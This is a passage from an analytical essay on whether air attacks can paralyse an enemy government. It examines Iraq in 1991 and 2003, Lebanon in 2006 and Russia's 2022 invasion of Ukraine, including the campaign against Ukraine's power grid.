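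Iraq also kept firing Soviet-designed Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, launching 33 in the first week, or nearly five a day. The rate then fell to about one and a half a day but partly recovered toward the end of the war. The crews moved their launchers mostly at night and used decoys that UN inspectors later could not tell from real launchers at more than 25 yards. The analysts came to believe that the crews got their orders only by landline or courier, which left the coalition little radio traffic to intercept or jam.

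According to the military blogger secretaryrofdefenserock in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, the coalition made roughly 1,500 strikes on Iraq's missile forces, and its aircrews and special forces reported destroying about 100 mobile launchers. Iraq had only about 36, and American intelligence could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any of them. Pilots saw a launch 42 times but managed to attack only eight times. On February 25 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers.

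Iraq's missile campaign failed to bring Israel into the war or split the coalition. The hunt for the launchers may have helped by slowing the launches and showing Israel that the coalition was trying to stop them. But the missile force kept operating, even though the coalition controlled the sky and made it a high-priority target.

Saddam could still communicate with the public and with his army. Iraqi radio broadcast throughout the war, and Bob Simon, an American television reporter held in Iraqi prisons, heard guards listening to Saddam's speeches. On February 25, after nearly six weeks of bombing, an order to withdraw apparently reached the troops in Kuwait. Pape thought an attacker would find short, simple orders like this one very hard to block.

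Iraq seems to have had more trouble tracking coalition forces than communicating with its own. During the bombing, the coalition moved much of its army west into the desert to attack around the Iraqi flank. Woods reproduces a map from a classified Iraqi history, written in 1994, that shows both sides' positions on February 15 but leaves out this buildup. The Iraqi historians may have omitted it for reasons other than ignorance, but if Iraqi commanders did not know about it, this is good evidence of the kind of disorientation Boyd wanted. Schwarzkopf had counted instead on Iraq being unable to move to block the flank attack once the bombing began, even if it knew about the attack.

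The regime's hardest test came after the ceasefire, when Shia Muslims in the south and Kurds in the north rebelled. The U.S. Air Force survey concluded that the war shook Saddam's government and temporarily loosened its control, and Western reporters found ordinary Iraqis willing to criticize him openly for the first time in years. But the revolts followed the army's defeat in Kuwait, so they are weak evidence of what bombing Baghdad could have done alone. Saddam also had enough loyal troops, and enough control over them, to crush both revolts.

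Iraq's government was not strategically paralyzed, since it could organize this on two fronts weeks after the bombing meant to disable it. At most, the bombing had slowed the government and deprived it of some information.

### Why the war was so short

Many airmen nevertheless thought that 1991 had proved them right. *Air Power Promises* quotes Donald Rice, then Air Force secretary, as writing that "air power technology caught up with air power theory". Cohen thought it was probably too soon to announce a new era of warfare. According to Davis, in *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War*, the strategic air campaign became the template for later American operations over Bosnia, Serbia and Afghanistan, and Warden's ideas strongly influenced the officers who planned the Balkan operations.

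The best evidence for this view comes from the battlefield. The Los Angeles Times article *Communications Gone, Iraqis Maneuvered in the Dark*, published days after the ceasefire, attributes much of the coalition's advantage to its attacks on Iraqi commanders' communications. Iraqi units could not follow the coalition's movements or coordinate counterattacks, and some tanks drove the wrong way. This sounds very much like paralysis, but it happened to an army under ground attack, and much of the damage was to the network that field commanders used among themselves. Strikes on Warden's inner ring might have contributed little to these failures.

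Pape gives more credit to the bombing of the Iraqi army itself. The U.S. Air Force survey supports this view for the front line, where it found that air attacks had destroyed morale and many soldiers were waiting to surrender when coalition troops arrived. Its support is weaker for the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. The bombing largely kept the Guard from moving but destroyed less than half of its heavy equipment before the ground war, and some units escaped with hundreds of tanks.

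The political scientist Daryl Press argues that coalition ground forces, not the air campaign, routed the Iraqi army. secretaryrofdefenserock calls this view contested but finds Press's point about damage estimates especially useful. Pilots tended to overestimate how much they had destroyed, because a half-buried tank looks much like scrap metal from 10,000 feet and the Iraqis put wreckage beside working vehicles to make them look destroyed. If so, coalition soldiers met more working tanks than the air campaign's figures implied, and beat them because of better training, better equipment and Iraqi mistakes.

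The Republican Guard is the best case for separating these explanations, because it kept much of its equipment and some of its units stood and fought. Those units lost badly, which supports Press's explanation. But they also fought without air cover and with poor information about where coalition forces were, so their defeat doesn't show that the coalition's ground forces would have done as well without the bombing.

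Neither Pape's explanation nor Press's depends on the government in Baghdad having been paralyzed. Front-line soldiers who have endured weeks of bombing may surrender even if their communications still work, and a tank crew that shoots badly will lose to a better one whether or not it can reach its headquarters. Iraq is therefore stronger evidence for the value of attacking an army from the air and on the ground together than for strategic paralysis.

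### Electricity, water and disease

The coalition did disable much of Iraqi civilian life. Water purification and sewage treatment depended on electricity. The planners knew by January 19, the third day of the war, when Deptula noted intelligence from Washington that Baghdad had lost power and, as a result, water. Rhonda Cornum, an American army doctor captured in late February, reported that surgeons in Baghdad could not at first operate on her because they had no electricity.

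The bombs killed relatively few civilians for such a large campaign. Greenpeace estimated 2,278 deaths across the country, and William Arkin, who inspected bombed sites for the organization, accepted that the strategic bombing had been precise and legal. More people died later. In May 1991 a Harvard team reported sharp increases in gastroenteritis, cholera, typhoid and malnutrition among Iraqi children. Arkin put civilian deaths above the normal rate between April and December 1991 at 70,000 to 90,000. A later estimate of all deaths from the war's indirect effects on health was 111,000.

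The U.S. Air Force survey disputes that the coalition was responsible for these deaths. It argues that planners could not have calculated such distant effects and reasonably expected Saddam to fall, after which coalition countries would have helped repair the grid. Instead he stayed in power and defied the United Nations, and economic sanctions continued. His government prioritized Baghdad in reconstruction, and officials and party members in distributing scarce goods. It also rejected the UN's conditions for selling oil to pay for food and medicine.

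The Iraqi government bears much of the blame. But Saddam's expected fall was an important part of the plan, and the bombing could not guarantee it. The planners had assumed the fifth premise, that the attacker can turn the interval into a lasting result. When that premise did not hold, civilians were left with the damage.

The analysts also note that Iraq repaired its grid faster than experts had predicted. Baghdad's main power plant was at 90 percent of its prewar capacity by mid-1992, though some had expected repairs to take two years. This suggests that the damage was not permanent, but the repairs came too late to help people who had drunk contaminated water in the summer of 1991.

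A less destructive attack might also have shut down the grid. Glosson wanted pilots to aim at transformers and switching yards, which would be easier to repair than generators, but his written guidance did not reach all the units until early February. By the end of the war, the coalition had hit boilers and generator halls about as often as the intended parts. It attacked 18 power plants, but intelligence analysts later concluded that hitting as few as three large ones at the same time would probably have been enough. The planners did not know this during the war, and clouds and slow reconnaissance made it hard to tell whether a plant was still running.

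It is much harder to say how many of the later deaths the blackout caused. People also died because of sanctions, the uprisings and their suppression, and shortages of food and medicine, and these problems made one another worse. A family without clean water, for example, might need medicine that the hospital didn't have. Arkin said, "You can't separate neat and clean bombing from postwar deaths." But if his lower figure is right and the blackout caused even one in twenty of those deaths, it killed 3,500 people, which is more than Greenpeace's estimate of the number killed by the bombs.

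## Shock and awe, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003

The United States and its allies had taken nearly six months to assemble more than half a million troops for the 1991 war. In *Shock and Awe* (Ullman and Wade, 1996), a group of American strategists and former commanders, including Charles Horner, who had run the air war against Iraq, proposed a way to win the next such war in days. They called it Rapid Dominance, and wanted an attack so fast and comprehensive that the enemy would conclude resistance was futile.

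### Attacking the will

Rapid Dominance had four requirements:

1. The attacker knows the enemy thoroughly, including its culture and how its leaders think.
2. The attacker acts before the enemy can react.
3. The attacker's forces fight with what Ullman and Wade called "brilliance", which might mean giving individual soldiers and pilots more authority.
4. The attacker controls what the enemy can see and hear, by disguising its own forces and spreading false information on a large scale.

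Ullman and Wade drew on a strange mixture of models. One was the stun grenade that British special forces use in hostage rescues, which briefly blinds and deafens people. Another was a parade in Haiti in the early 1800s. As they tell it, a few battalions marched past French visitors repeatedly, until the French believed they faced tens of thousands of men.

The most notorious model was the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Ullman and Wade hoped that conventional weapons could, in extreme cases, have the same effect on an enemy as the atomic bombs had on Japan. They admitted that this might be impossible without unacceptable destruction, and that American leaders might refuse to try.

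Japan's surrender is a questionable precedent for shock and awe. *Regime Change from the Sky* (Smith, 2026) points out that by August 1945 Japan had also lost its sea supply lines and many of its cities, and the Soviet Union had just entered the war against it. Japan also still had a working government. The emperor kept his throne, which mattered greatly in the decision to surrender, and nearly all of his forces obeyed when he announced it.

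Unlike physical paralysis, shock and awe depends on someone on the other side who can order a surrender and be obeyed. Boyd also aimed at the enemy's mind, but he sought to cause confusion and disorder, while Ullman and Wade wanted the enemy to decide to submit.

They also wanted physical paralysis. The attacker would take away the enemy's ability to command and supply its forces and to organize its society, and might control its food production and water supply. Pape would class some of this as punishment. Such paralysis also risks disabling the government whose surrender the attacker is waiting for.

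### From Kosovo to Baghdad

NATO's next attempt to bomb a government into submission began gradually in March 1999, when it attacked Yugoslavia to make the president, Slobodan Milosevic, withdraw his forces from Kosovo. Many Western officials expected him to yield within days, but he held out for 78. According to Smith, the reasons he gave in are still contested. Besides the damage from the bombing, Milosevic faced economic strain, political pressure at home and the prospect of a ground invasion, and Russia had begun pressing him to accept terms. Paralysis doesn't explain the result, because his army left Kosovo in good order when he told it to. Michael Short, NATO's air commander, thought the alliance should have hit Belgrade hard on the first night, and by 2003 American officials were promising that kind of opening in Iraq.

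The plan was to send in ground forces first and begin the heavy bombing afterward, but a tip about Saddam Hussein's whereabouts reversed the order, as Stout (2014) recounts in *(W)Archives*. Before dawn on March 20, two F-117 stealth aircraft bombed Dora Farms, on the southeastern side of Baghdad, aiming for a bunker that turned out not to exist. Up to 40 cruise missiles followed. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* reports that the attack killed one civilian and wounded fourteen.

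Saddam had reportedly not been to the farm since 1995. *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a study by the US military's Joint Center for Operational Analysis based on captured documents and interviews with his commanders, describes his movements that morning. He drove to his secretary's house to find out what had happened, then went to a safe house and wrote a speech by hand, because he had no staff with him. He had to wear large glasses to read it on television, and some people in the coalition wondered whether they were watching a double.

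The main air attack came on March 21. Coalition aircraft flew nearly 2,000 sorties that day, about half of them strikes, according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World Special* reported that the U.S. Navy had fired more than 725 Tomahawk cruise missiles by April 5. Almost two-thirds of the bombs dropped during the war were precision weapons, compared with 8 percent in 1991.

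American and British troops were already in Iraq by then. Iraqi commanders had expected weeks of bombing before any invasion, as in 1991, and the early ground attack surprised them. The US 3rd Infantry Division drove northwest along the Euphrates while the 1st Marine Division advanced farther east. Both divisions bypassed most of the southern cities, where Iraqi leaders had expected them to stop and fight.

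According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What Happened to Shock and Awe?*, people were asking where the shock and awe had gone even before Baghdad fell on April 9. The campaign was very fast by ordinary standards, but Ullman and Wade had imagined shutting Iraq down in days or even hours with a much smaller force. The Air Force Association's *Gulf War II* counts 466,985 American and allied personnel in the war, nearly as many as in 1991.

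### Fifty strikes on leaders

The attack on Dora Farms was the first of fifty air strikes on Iraqi leaders. Human Rights Watch found that none killed its intended target. Its researchers investigated four of the strikes in detail and counted 42 civilian deaths from those four.

In many of these attacks, American intelligence aimed the bombs using the position from a GPS chip in a satellite phone. The manufacturer claimed accuracy only to within 100 meters, so the caller could have been anywhere in an area of 31,400 square meters. The bombs were far more accurate. Half of the satellite-guided bombs of the type used in one such attack could be expected to land within 13 meters of their aimpoint. The phone's position also didn't prove who was holding it.

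On April 7 a B-1 bomber dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on a house in Baghdad's Mansur district, 45 minutes after intelligence suggested that Saddam was there. American officers praised the speed of the attack, which killed an estimated 18 civilians but not Saddam. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that there had been too little time to estimate the risk to civilians adequately. Ullman and Wade wanted both rapidity and near-total knowledge, but in Mansur the Americans gained speed by acting on poor information.

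The strikes did weaken Saddam's command indirectly, because he had to hide from them. When he wanted to see a minister, he sent a messenger by car to a team that knew where the minister was staying. Guards then drove the minister to a meeting point, where he changed to a car with black curtains, and on to a safe house. Nobody could bring a phone or even a watch. These precautions kept Saddam alive, but they left him poorly informed about the war and often unable to direct it in time.

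### What bombing broke and what Saddam had already broken

The best evidence for shock and awe comes from the Al-Nida Division, a Republican Guard armored division that defended the eastern approach to Baghdad. It had Iraq's best equipment, and its commander, who came from Saddam's home region of Tikrit, had more freedom to train and plan than most other commanders.

The division never fought American ground troops. It started the war with 13,000 soldiers and had fewer than 1,000 by the time it took up its final positions in Baghdad. About 50 of its more than 500 armored vehicles made it back across the Diyala River. Most of the missing soldiers had deserted. In one attack, aircraft hit an artillery battalion's guns, men and ammunition at the same time, although the battalion had hidden them in three separate places. The soldiers had read in American leaflets what would happen, and the bombing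 convinced them that it was true.

Bombing also destroyed the communications switches in the division's old headquarters. The commander had a satellite phone but feared that using it would bring an air strike, so he spent much of his time driving between his units. This is fairly close to what Ullman and Wade had in mind, but it happened to soldiers in the field, who had no power to surrender the country and went home instead.

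Saddam had done more than the bombers to disable his army's command. He thought a coup was the greatest danger he faced and organized the army to prevent one. Most Republican Guard commanders could not move a brigade without permission from Baghdad. At least five security organizations watched each senior officer, and a private meeting between generals could look like a conspiracy. Saddam gave command of the Special Republican Guard, which protected the regime's leaders, to a cousin who spent most of the war in hiding. A fellow general said the cousin was chosen because he was not intelligent enough to threaten the regime or brave enough to join anyone else's plot.

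Raad Hamdani, a more capable general, led the corps that defended Baghdad's southern approaches. By late March he had worked out that the main American attack was coming up the west side of the Euphrates and would pass through a gap near Karbala. His patrols had found a large American supply base in the desert to the south, which supported this view.

On April 2 Hamdani met with Qusay, Saddam's younger son, who had little military experience but supervised the Republican Guard. The defense minister brought a message from Saddam that the attack from the south was a trick and that the real one would come from Jordan. Hamdani argued that this was the opposite of what he was facing. Qusay nevertheless sent what remained of the Al-Nida Division northwest, away from the Americans. Before the meeting ended, Hamdani learned that American tanks were moving toward the Al-Qa'id bridge over the Euphrates,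 southwest of Baghdad.

Hamdani had wanted to blow up this bridge since March 23, but Saddam had forbidden it. He had explosives laid there anyway and told a trusted colonel to use them if the Americans came near. Hamdani's chief of staff then told the colonel to ignore the order, because security men would kill Hamdani if he destroyed the bridge. When the charges went off, they damaged only one of its two spans. The Americans crossed and drove on to Baghdad.

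The coalition helped cause Saddam's mistake about Jordan. On the first day it put at least 34 Iraqi observation posts out of action, many of them in the west, and small groups of its special forces then roamed the western desert. Iraqi reports described these groups as a large armored force. Boyd would have recognized this as disorientation. But misleading Russian intelligence also supported Saddam's belief, and party officials in the south kept sending him news of imaginary victories. His government could have corrected the error if it had listened to Hamdani.

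The two generals' experiences help to separate the effects of the bombing from those of Saddam's rule. Al-Nida's commander had considerable freedom, but air attack still destroyed his division. Hamdani understood the American plan, but his superiors ignored him. Bombing therefore did much to remove Iraq's soldiers from the war but had much less to do with the failures of Iraq's leadership. Iraq's army had also been weakening for a decade under sanctions, earlier bombing and Saddam's habit of promoting relatives, according to DVIDS's *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime*.

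Airpower advocates complain that histories of the invasion concentrate on the ground forces, and a review of Lambeth's *The Unseen War* (2013) praises the book for correcting this. Al-Nida's collapse supports the advocates. But Hamdani's corps still had units that could fight when the 3rd Infantry Division reached them. Those units counterattacked at the bridge on the night of April 2–3, without night-vision equipment, and lost every tank they sent.

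### Ullman's reply

Ullman objected during the war, with good reason, that the campaign did not match what his group had proposed. The war began with a hurried attack on an empty farm. Aircraft did not hit telephone exchanges and other telecommunications sites until the night of March 27, a week into the war. The coalition largely avoided destroying the electricity supply and never tried to shut down the whole country at once.

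The Americans had a good reason to leave Iraq's power supply working in 2003. They expected to run the country after the war, and the loss of electricity in 1991 had contributed to disease among civilians. An attack closer to Ullman's concept of shock and awe would have left them with more to repair.

The concept is also hard to prove wrong. Ullman and Wade called for "near total or absolute knowledge" of the enemy, the environment and the attacker's own forces. No army has had this, so a defender of the theory can always say that a failed campaign did not meet its requirements. The invasion of Iraq is a fair test of a more modest claim, that a much stronger attacker can use precise weapons and speed to make a government give up. Iraq's government never gave up, although Saddam reportedly seemed to accept on April 6 that his regime was finished. He spent the next day planning to divide Baghdad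 into four sectors, each under a party loyalist who would defend it to the death.

### Nobody to surrender

The Iraqi state kept working in small ways almost until American soldiers arrived, and stopped when its officials left. On the regime's last day, military intelligence complained in a memo about delays in returning deserters to their units.

In the southern city of Samawah, party leaders disappeared on April 3 without telling their guards where they were going, and by the next morning mobs were looting the city. Much the same happened in Baghdad a few days later, on a far larger scale. Looters stripped most government ministries, along with hospitals and the national museum. American troops mostly stood by because there were too few of them and they had no orders to act as police.

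No Iraqi leader signed a surrender. Saddam was in hiding, and his generals had taken off their uniforms and gone home. The Americans had governed occupied Japan through the emperor and a civil service that was still working, but in Iraq they had nobody who could tell the army to hand over its weapons, keep the police at work or speak for the people who had lost power.

The occupation authority made this worse. In May 2003 its head, Paul Bremer, barred senior members of Saddam's Ba'ath Party from government jobs and formally dissolved the army. Hundreds of thousands of men with military training lost their pay and status. Bremer argued, largely correctly, that the army had already dissolved itself and that looters had wrecked its barracks. His critics replied that most of the soldiers could have been called back, and that some American officers had already begun trying to recall them.

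Armed resistance grew through the summer. It included former officers, party members, tribal fighters, Sunni Islamists and foreign volunteers, and Shia militias later fought the occupiers too. These groups had different aims, and some fought one another. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis found no evidence that Saddam's government had a national plan for guerrilla war, so the insurgency seems to have begun without one. It also continued without Saddam, and the fighting was worse in the year after American soldiers captured him in December 2003.

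About 140 American troops died before President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat on May 1, 2003. More than 4,000 died between then and the American withdrawal in 2011, as did well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

The invasion of Iraq is the most important evidence on the fifth premise of the paralysis argument, that the attacker can turn the interval of paralysis into a lasting result. Unlike the airmen of 1991, the coalition had an army that went all the way to the capital while the enemy was in disorder. If the only aim was to remove Saddam, the invasion succeeded, and the result lasted. But Bush also wanted a stable and friendly Iraq, which Iraqis would have to help build. The case fits Schelling's rule that brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration. The invasion had removed the people who could have organized that collaboration, and the Americans had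 not prepared a replacement.

Better decisions might have prevented the insurgency or kept it small. In February 2003 Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told Congress that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers, and the administration rejected his estimate. A larger force might have stopped the looting and guarded the arms depots. Even so, shock would not have made victory possible with a small force, because the attacker would have needed more troops to hold Iraq than to defeat its army, and for years.

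### Lebanon and the retreat from effects

Ullman had compared his ideas with effects-based operations, Deptula's method of planning backward from the result an attacker wants. In the years after Deptula described the method in 2001, US Joint Forces Command, which developed ideas for all the American services, expanded it into a way to analyze an entire country. Its planners tried to map an enemy's political, military, economic and social systems and predict how a blow to one would affect the others.

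Israel's armed forces adopted some of this thinking shortly before using it in Lebanon. On July 12, 2006, fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, crossed the border and captured two Israeli soldiers. Dan Halutz, Israel's chief of staff and a former air force commander, relied mainly on bombing. On the first night his aircraft destroyed many of Hezbollah's larger rockets in little more than half an hour. They then wrecked its headquarters district in Beirut, along with bridges, roads and the capital's airport.

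Hezbollah kept firing its short-range rockets, which were small, cheap and hidden all over southern Lebanon. The crews needed few instructions to launch them. They fired about 4,000 in 34 days, an average of nearly 120 a day, and more than 200 on the last full day of the war. Hezbollah's infantry fought from prepared positions in the border villages. Israel sent in few ground troops at first and began a large offensive only days before the ceasefire. The war killed about 1,100 people in Lebanon and 160 Israelis.

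The border was mostly quiet after the war until 2023. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said soon after the war that he would not have ordered the kidnapping if he had known how Israel would respond. This suggests the bombing worked to some extent as punishment, but it did not paralyze Hezbollah, which could still fight and coordinate a ceasefire on the final day.

In August 2008 General James Mattis, the head of Joint Forces Command, told his organization to stop using effects-based operations and the related methods of analysis. Citing Israel's experience in Lebanon, he argued that the approach required more knowledge of the enemy than anyone could have and assumed that people would react predictably. He also thought it encouraged headquarters to control too much, when American commanders needed subordinates who could act without detailed orders.

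Mattis made an exception for closed systems such as power grids, where engineers can calculate what will happen if a part fails. He did not believe that planners could do the same for a government or a society. Air force officers objected that he had blamed a sound idea for the faults of an overgrown planning procedure, and the air force kept teaching effects-based planning.

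## Russia's attempt to topple Ukraine's government in days

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022 depended on predicting how a government or a society would react to an attack, which James Mattis had doubted planners could do. Russian planners expected the Ukrainian state to stop functioning within days, leaving their army little serious fighting to do.

Much of what is publicly known about the plan comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) is based on captured Russian orders and data from Ukraine's general staff. *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023) covers Russia's spies and is based on captured material and interviews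 with Ukrainian intelligence officers. Both studies rely heavily on Ukrainian sources. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, a Ukrainian general, took part in the decisions he describes, and he and his colleagues call their account testimony rather than scholarship.

### The ten-day plan

In July 2021 the FSB, Russia's main security service, expanded a section of about two dozen people into a directorate of more than 200 and told it to plan the occupation of Ukraine. FSB surveys suggested that Ukrainians were politically apathetic and distrusted their leaders. The timetable was short:

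| Time | What Russia expected |
|---|---|
| 13 to 18 hours after the invasion | Troops reach blocking positions around Kyiv |
| 72 hours | Troops occupy Kyiv |
| 10 days | The army mops up scattered units while the security services take over |
| August 2022 | Russia can annex the country |

Russia planned to strike air defenses, headquarters, airfields and ammunition depots with missiles and aircraft. Troops in helicopters would seize the airfield at Hostomel, just outside Kyiv, so that more could fly in, while armored columns drove south from Belarus. Special forces would kill or capture Ukraine's leaders. Other units would take the central bank, the power stations and the parliament, where pro-Russian members would form a "Movement for Peace" and ban resistance. Regions that fought on would lose electricity, water and money. Russia left power stations and railways off its first target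 list because it wanted to use them.

According to Watling and colleagues, Russia's plan relied on "paralysis of the central Ukrainian apparatus" and the surrender of isolated units. Russia had spent decades recruiting senior Ukrainian officials. These officials built networks of subordinates, many of whom didn't know they were working for Moscow. When the invasion began, middle-ranking agents were to stop answering messages or leave their posts, which would cut the government off from its troops. Others would tell local commanders that they were outnumbered and that resistance would waste lives. Few agents were supposed to seize power themselves. Instead, they would come forward once Russian troops arrived, call for peace and take posts in local government.

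Boyd had wanted to break the bonds of trust that let people coordinate. Russia had agents on the inside to do this.

### A day of disorder

The plan worked in some places. National guardsmen at the Chornobyl nuclear plant asked the plant's head of security what to do, and he advised them to surrender. Russia took the site within two hours without a fight. In the south, Russian troops captured Melitopol and Kherson with little fighting.

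Russia also surprised Ukraine. Ukrainian intelligence expected the main attack in the eastern Donbas region, where the army kept about half of its maneuver forces. North of Kyiv, Russian troops outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1.

*The Russian Air War and Ukrainian Requirements for Air Defence* (Bronk, Reynolds and Watling, 2022) reports that Russian aircraft flew about 140 sorties a day at first and attacked more than 100 radars, bases, depots and missile positions in three days. Within 48 hours, Russia had attacked about 75 percent of Ukraine's stationary air defense sites. It also jammed radars and damaged command posts, and a cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat disrupted communications. For about a day, many Ukrainian air defense systems were intact but could not work together.

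This had a measurable effect. Ukraine shot down only 12 to 18 percent of Russian cruise missiles in the first phase of the war, compared with 40 to 60 percent in the second.

### How the air defenses recovered

Ukraine began moving ammunition out of its main depots a week before the invasion, but dispersed its aircraft and air defense systems only hours before. As a result, Russia attacked only about 10 percent of Ukraine's mobile air defense sites in the first 48 hours.

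Russian planners worked through a fixed list of targets, some of which had not been military sites for years. When they learned that a launcher had moved, they added the new position without deleting the old one, so the strike often came too late. The number of weapons they assigned to a target had little to do with its size. More than three-quarters of medium-altitude daylight bombing attacks involved a single aircraft, which made the damage inconsistent and hard to assess. Aircraft seldom returned to attack targets they had failed to destroy.

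Russian commanders also tended to assume that a strike had succeeded unless they had evidence that it hadn't. The Ukrainians took advantage of this by photographing bombed hangars, printing the pattern of damage on sheets, clearing the rubble and parking aircraft under the sheets. Air defense crews whose sites still worked reported by radio that they had been destroyed, and Russian pilots then planned routes past them.

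Russia's jamming also kept its own ground troops from talking to one another, so Russia cut it back after two days, and Ukrainian missile batteries that had moved to new positions began to recover. From early March, Russian aircraft could fly over Ukrainian-held territory only at very low altitude. That left Russia dependent on cruise and ballistic missiles, and Bronk and colleagues found that its limited barrages did no strategically decisive damage in the first seven months.

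### Why Kyiv held

The landing at Hostomel came in two waves of ten helicopters. Ukrainian soldiers shot down two from the first wave with shoulder-fired missiles. Artillery then shelled the Russians on the airfield, and a mechanized counterattack drove them off it.

The columns that were supposed to follow were badly unprepared. To keep the invasion secret, Russia had told most units about it no more than 24 hours in advance. They lacked ammunition, fuel, food and working communications, and their maps were so old that whole towns were missing. Many soldiers arrived in towns with unloaded weapons. Some asked residents where they were, and the residents reported them to Ukrainian forces, whose artillery then fired on them.

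President Volodymyr Zelenskyy stayed in Kyiv, although officials had urged him to leave. Ukraine's security service found and destroyed the groups Russia had sent into the city to target Ukraine's leaders. Nearly every Ukrainian general and colonel received messages urging surrender or inaction, some from Russian officers they knew, but the army kept fighting.

Many units fought without waiting for instructions. Ukrainian soldiers had been fighting Russian-backed forces in Donbas since 2014 and had long discussed what they would do if Russia attacked in force. Near Chernihiv, the 1st Tank Brigade was surrounded but kept ambushing Russian columns in the forest at ranges of 100 to 200 meters. Halvia's sealed orders would have created the same difficulty for its neighbor, because soldiers who see enemy tanks on the road can tell they are under attack without hearing from the capital.

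Local initiative alone would probably not have been enough. Zabrodskyi and colleagues credit the massed fire of two artillery brigades with stopping the attack on Kyiv. The army also formed new battalions from reservists, cadets and the staff of its military academies. Engineers used dams and sluices to raise the Irpin, a small river, by at least half a meter, which made it a serious obstacle. All this took coordination, so the central leadership was still working.

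Meanwhile, Russian commanders lost track of where their own units were. Zabrodskyi and colleagues describe the result as "paralysis in command decisions". Senior officers did not get a clear picture of the battle until late March, and by then their troops near Kyiv were under fire from both flanks and at risk of encirclement. Russia had withdrawn them by early April.

### Bad execution or a bad theory?

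Defenders of strategic paralysis can argue that Russia executed it badly. CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* attributes the failure partly to poor military planning, logistical problems and low readiness. Zabrodskyi and colleagues go further, saying the plan "could have succeeded" if Russia had carried it out competently. If the columns had reached Kyiv on schedule, a day or two of disorder in the air defenses might have been enough. Watling and colleagues think many of the agents would also have cooperated if Russian troops had controlled the cities.

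The argument is reasonable, and Russia's failure in Ukraine doesn't prove that such a plan must fail. But several of the mistakes followed from relying on paralysis. Russia hid the plan from its own soldiers to achieve surprise. It sent them in road columns with few supplies because it expected little organized resistance. It had no fallback if a quick victory proved impossible. An attacker who corrects these mistakes by briefing the troops, stockpiling ammunition and preparing for heavy fighting gives the enemy more warning and is planning something much closer to an ordinary invasion.

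Russia's successes in the south are also weaker evidence than they seem. Ukraine had no major units guarding the approach from Crimea, so Russia might have taken Kherson quickly even if every Ukrainian official had stayed at his post.

### What the attacker can know in advance

The second premise of the paralysis argument is that the attacker can find and hit the vital points almost at once. Russia was unusually well placed to find them. It had photographed Ukraine from space for a decade, accurately mapped many military sites, and had agents in parliament, the ministries and the intelligence services. The FSB also assumed it could control occupied areas if 8 percent of the population collaborated, willingly or not, and Ukrainian intelligence later concluded that this was broadly correct.

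Russia was much worse at judging what would happen when it attacked. Its planners seem to have assumed that Ukraine's forces were as dependent on orders from above as their own. Its agents exaggerated their influence, and exiled Ukrainian officials in Moscow had reasons to encourage an invasion. The security services had orders to prepare an occupation by a certain date, not to assess whether it would work. According to the BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service asked Vladimir Putin for more time but didn't get it.

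More honest reporting would have corrected only some of these errors. Watling and colleagues give the example of a police officer who sells information to someone he takes for another Ukrainian official. Once he realizes that the information may guide Russian tanks into his city, he may no longer want to help. No spy could have reliably predicted his choice, because he had never faced it before. Information about mobile targets also goes out of date when they move.

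It's fair to assume that a capable attacker knows where the enemy's buildings are. But assuming that the attacker also knows how people will behave once those buildings are gone would mean assuming most of what the theory of strategic paralysis is supposed to prove.

### The war on the grid

Russia began to destroy Ukraine's power system after failing to capture it. On October 10, 2022, it launched the first of the large missile attacks that *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) describes. In the first winter it concentrated on the high-voltage substations that connect the network, using cheap Iranian-designed drones as well as missiles. From March 2024 it targeted the power plants.

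The table shows Ukraine's capacity at different times. The first four figures come from the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, and cover plants that operators can turn on when needed. The last two come from *Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead* and may count plants slightly differently.

| Time | Generating capacity, gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Before the 2022 invasion | 38 |
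| After the first year of war | 19 |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 |
| Before the winter of 2024–25 | 15 |
| Before the winter of 2025–26 | 17.6 |
| After the winter of 2025–26 | Under 10 |

Russian occupation, rather than bombing, caused some of the first year's loss. The later figures reflect both destruction and repair. Ukraine added more than 5 gigawatts between the spring of 2024 and the autumn of 2025, then lost more than 7 in one winter. It has also surrounded substations with sandbags, anti-drone nets and reinforced concrete, which the IEA says have helped repel some attacks.

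According to Green Deal Ukraina, a Ukrainian energy think tank, Russia's earlier attacks had aimed to collapse the whole grid, but in the winter of 2025–26 it concentrated on leaving Kyiv and other large cities cold and dark, and attacked the plants that heat them. Léry Moffat (2026) reports in *Chart of the week* that in January, the coldest in more than a decade, Russia launched 4,442 drones and 135 missiles at Ukraine, most of them at energy targets. Winter demand can reach 18 gigawatts, but Ukraine had under 10 gigawatts of its own and at most 2 from the European Union. It could be at least 6 gigawatts short at the worst times, and it managed the gap with rolling blackouts.

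Russia has intensified its attacks again. Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes on the energy sector between September and late November 2026, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026), and most regions had scheduled power cuts. One attack in mid-October damaged 26 sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. On November 3, missiles and drones stopped three power plants in one night and morning, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes three DTEK power plants, forcing all to halt electricity generation* (2026). Mukhina's *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (2026) reports that Russia is now hitting some equipment again before crews finish repairing it.

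DiXi Group, another Ukrainian think tank, expects the shortages to last until the end of March 2027 even without major new strikes. It forecasts that 11 to 12 percent of demand could go unmet over the winter, with a gap of up to 6.7 gigawatts at peak hours (Izvestia Ukraine, *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року*, 2026).

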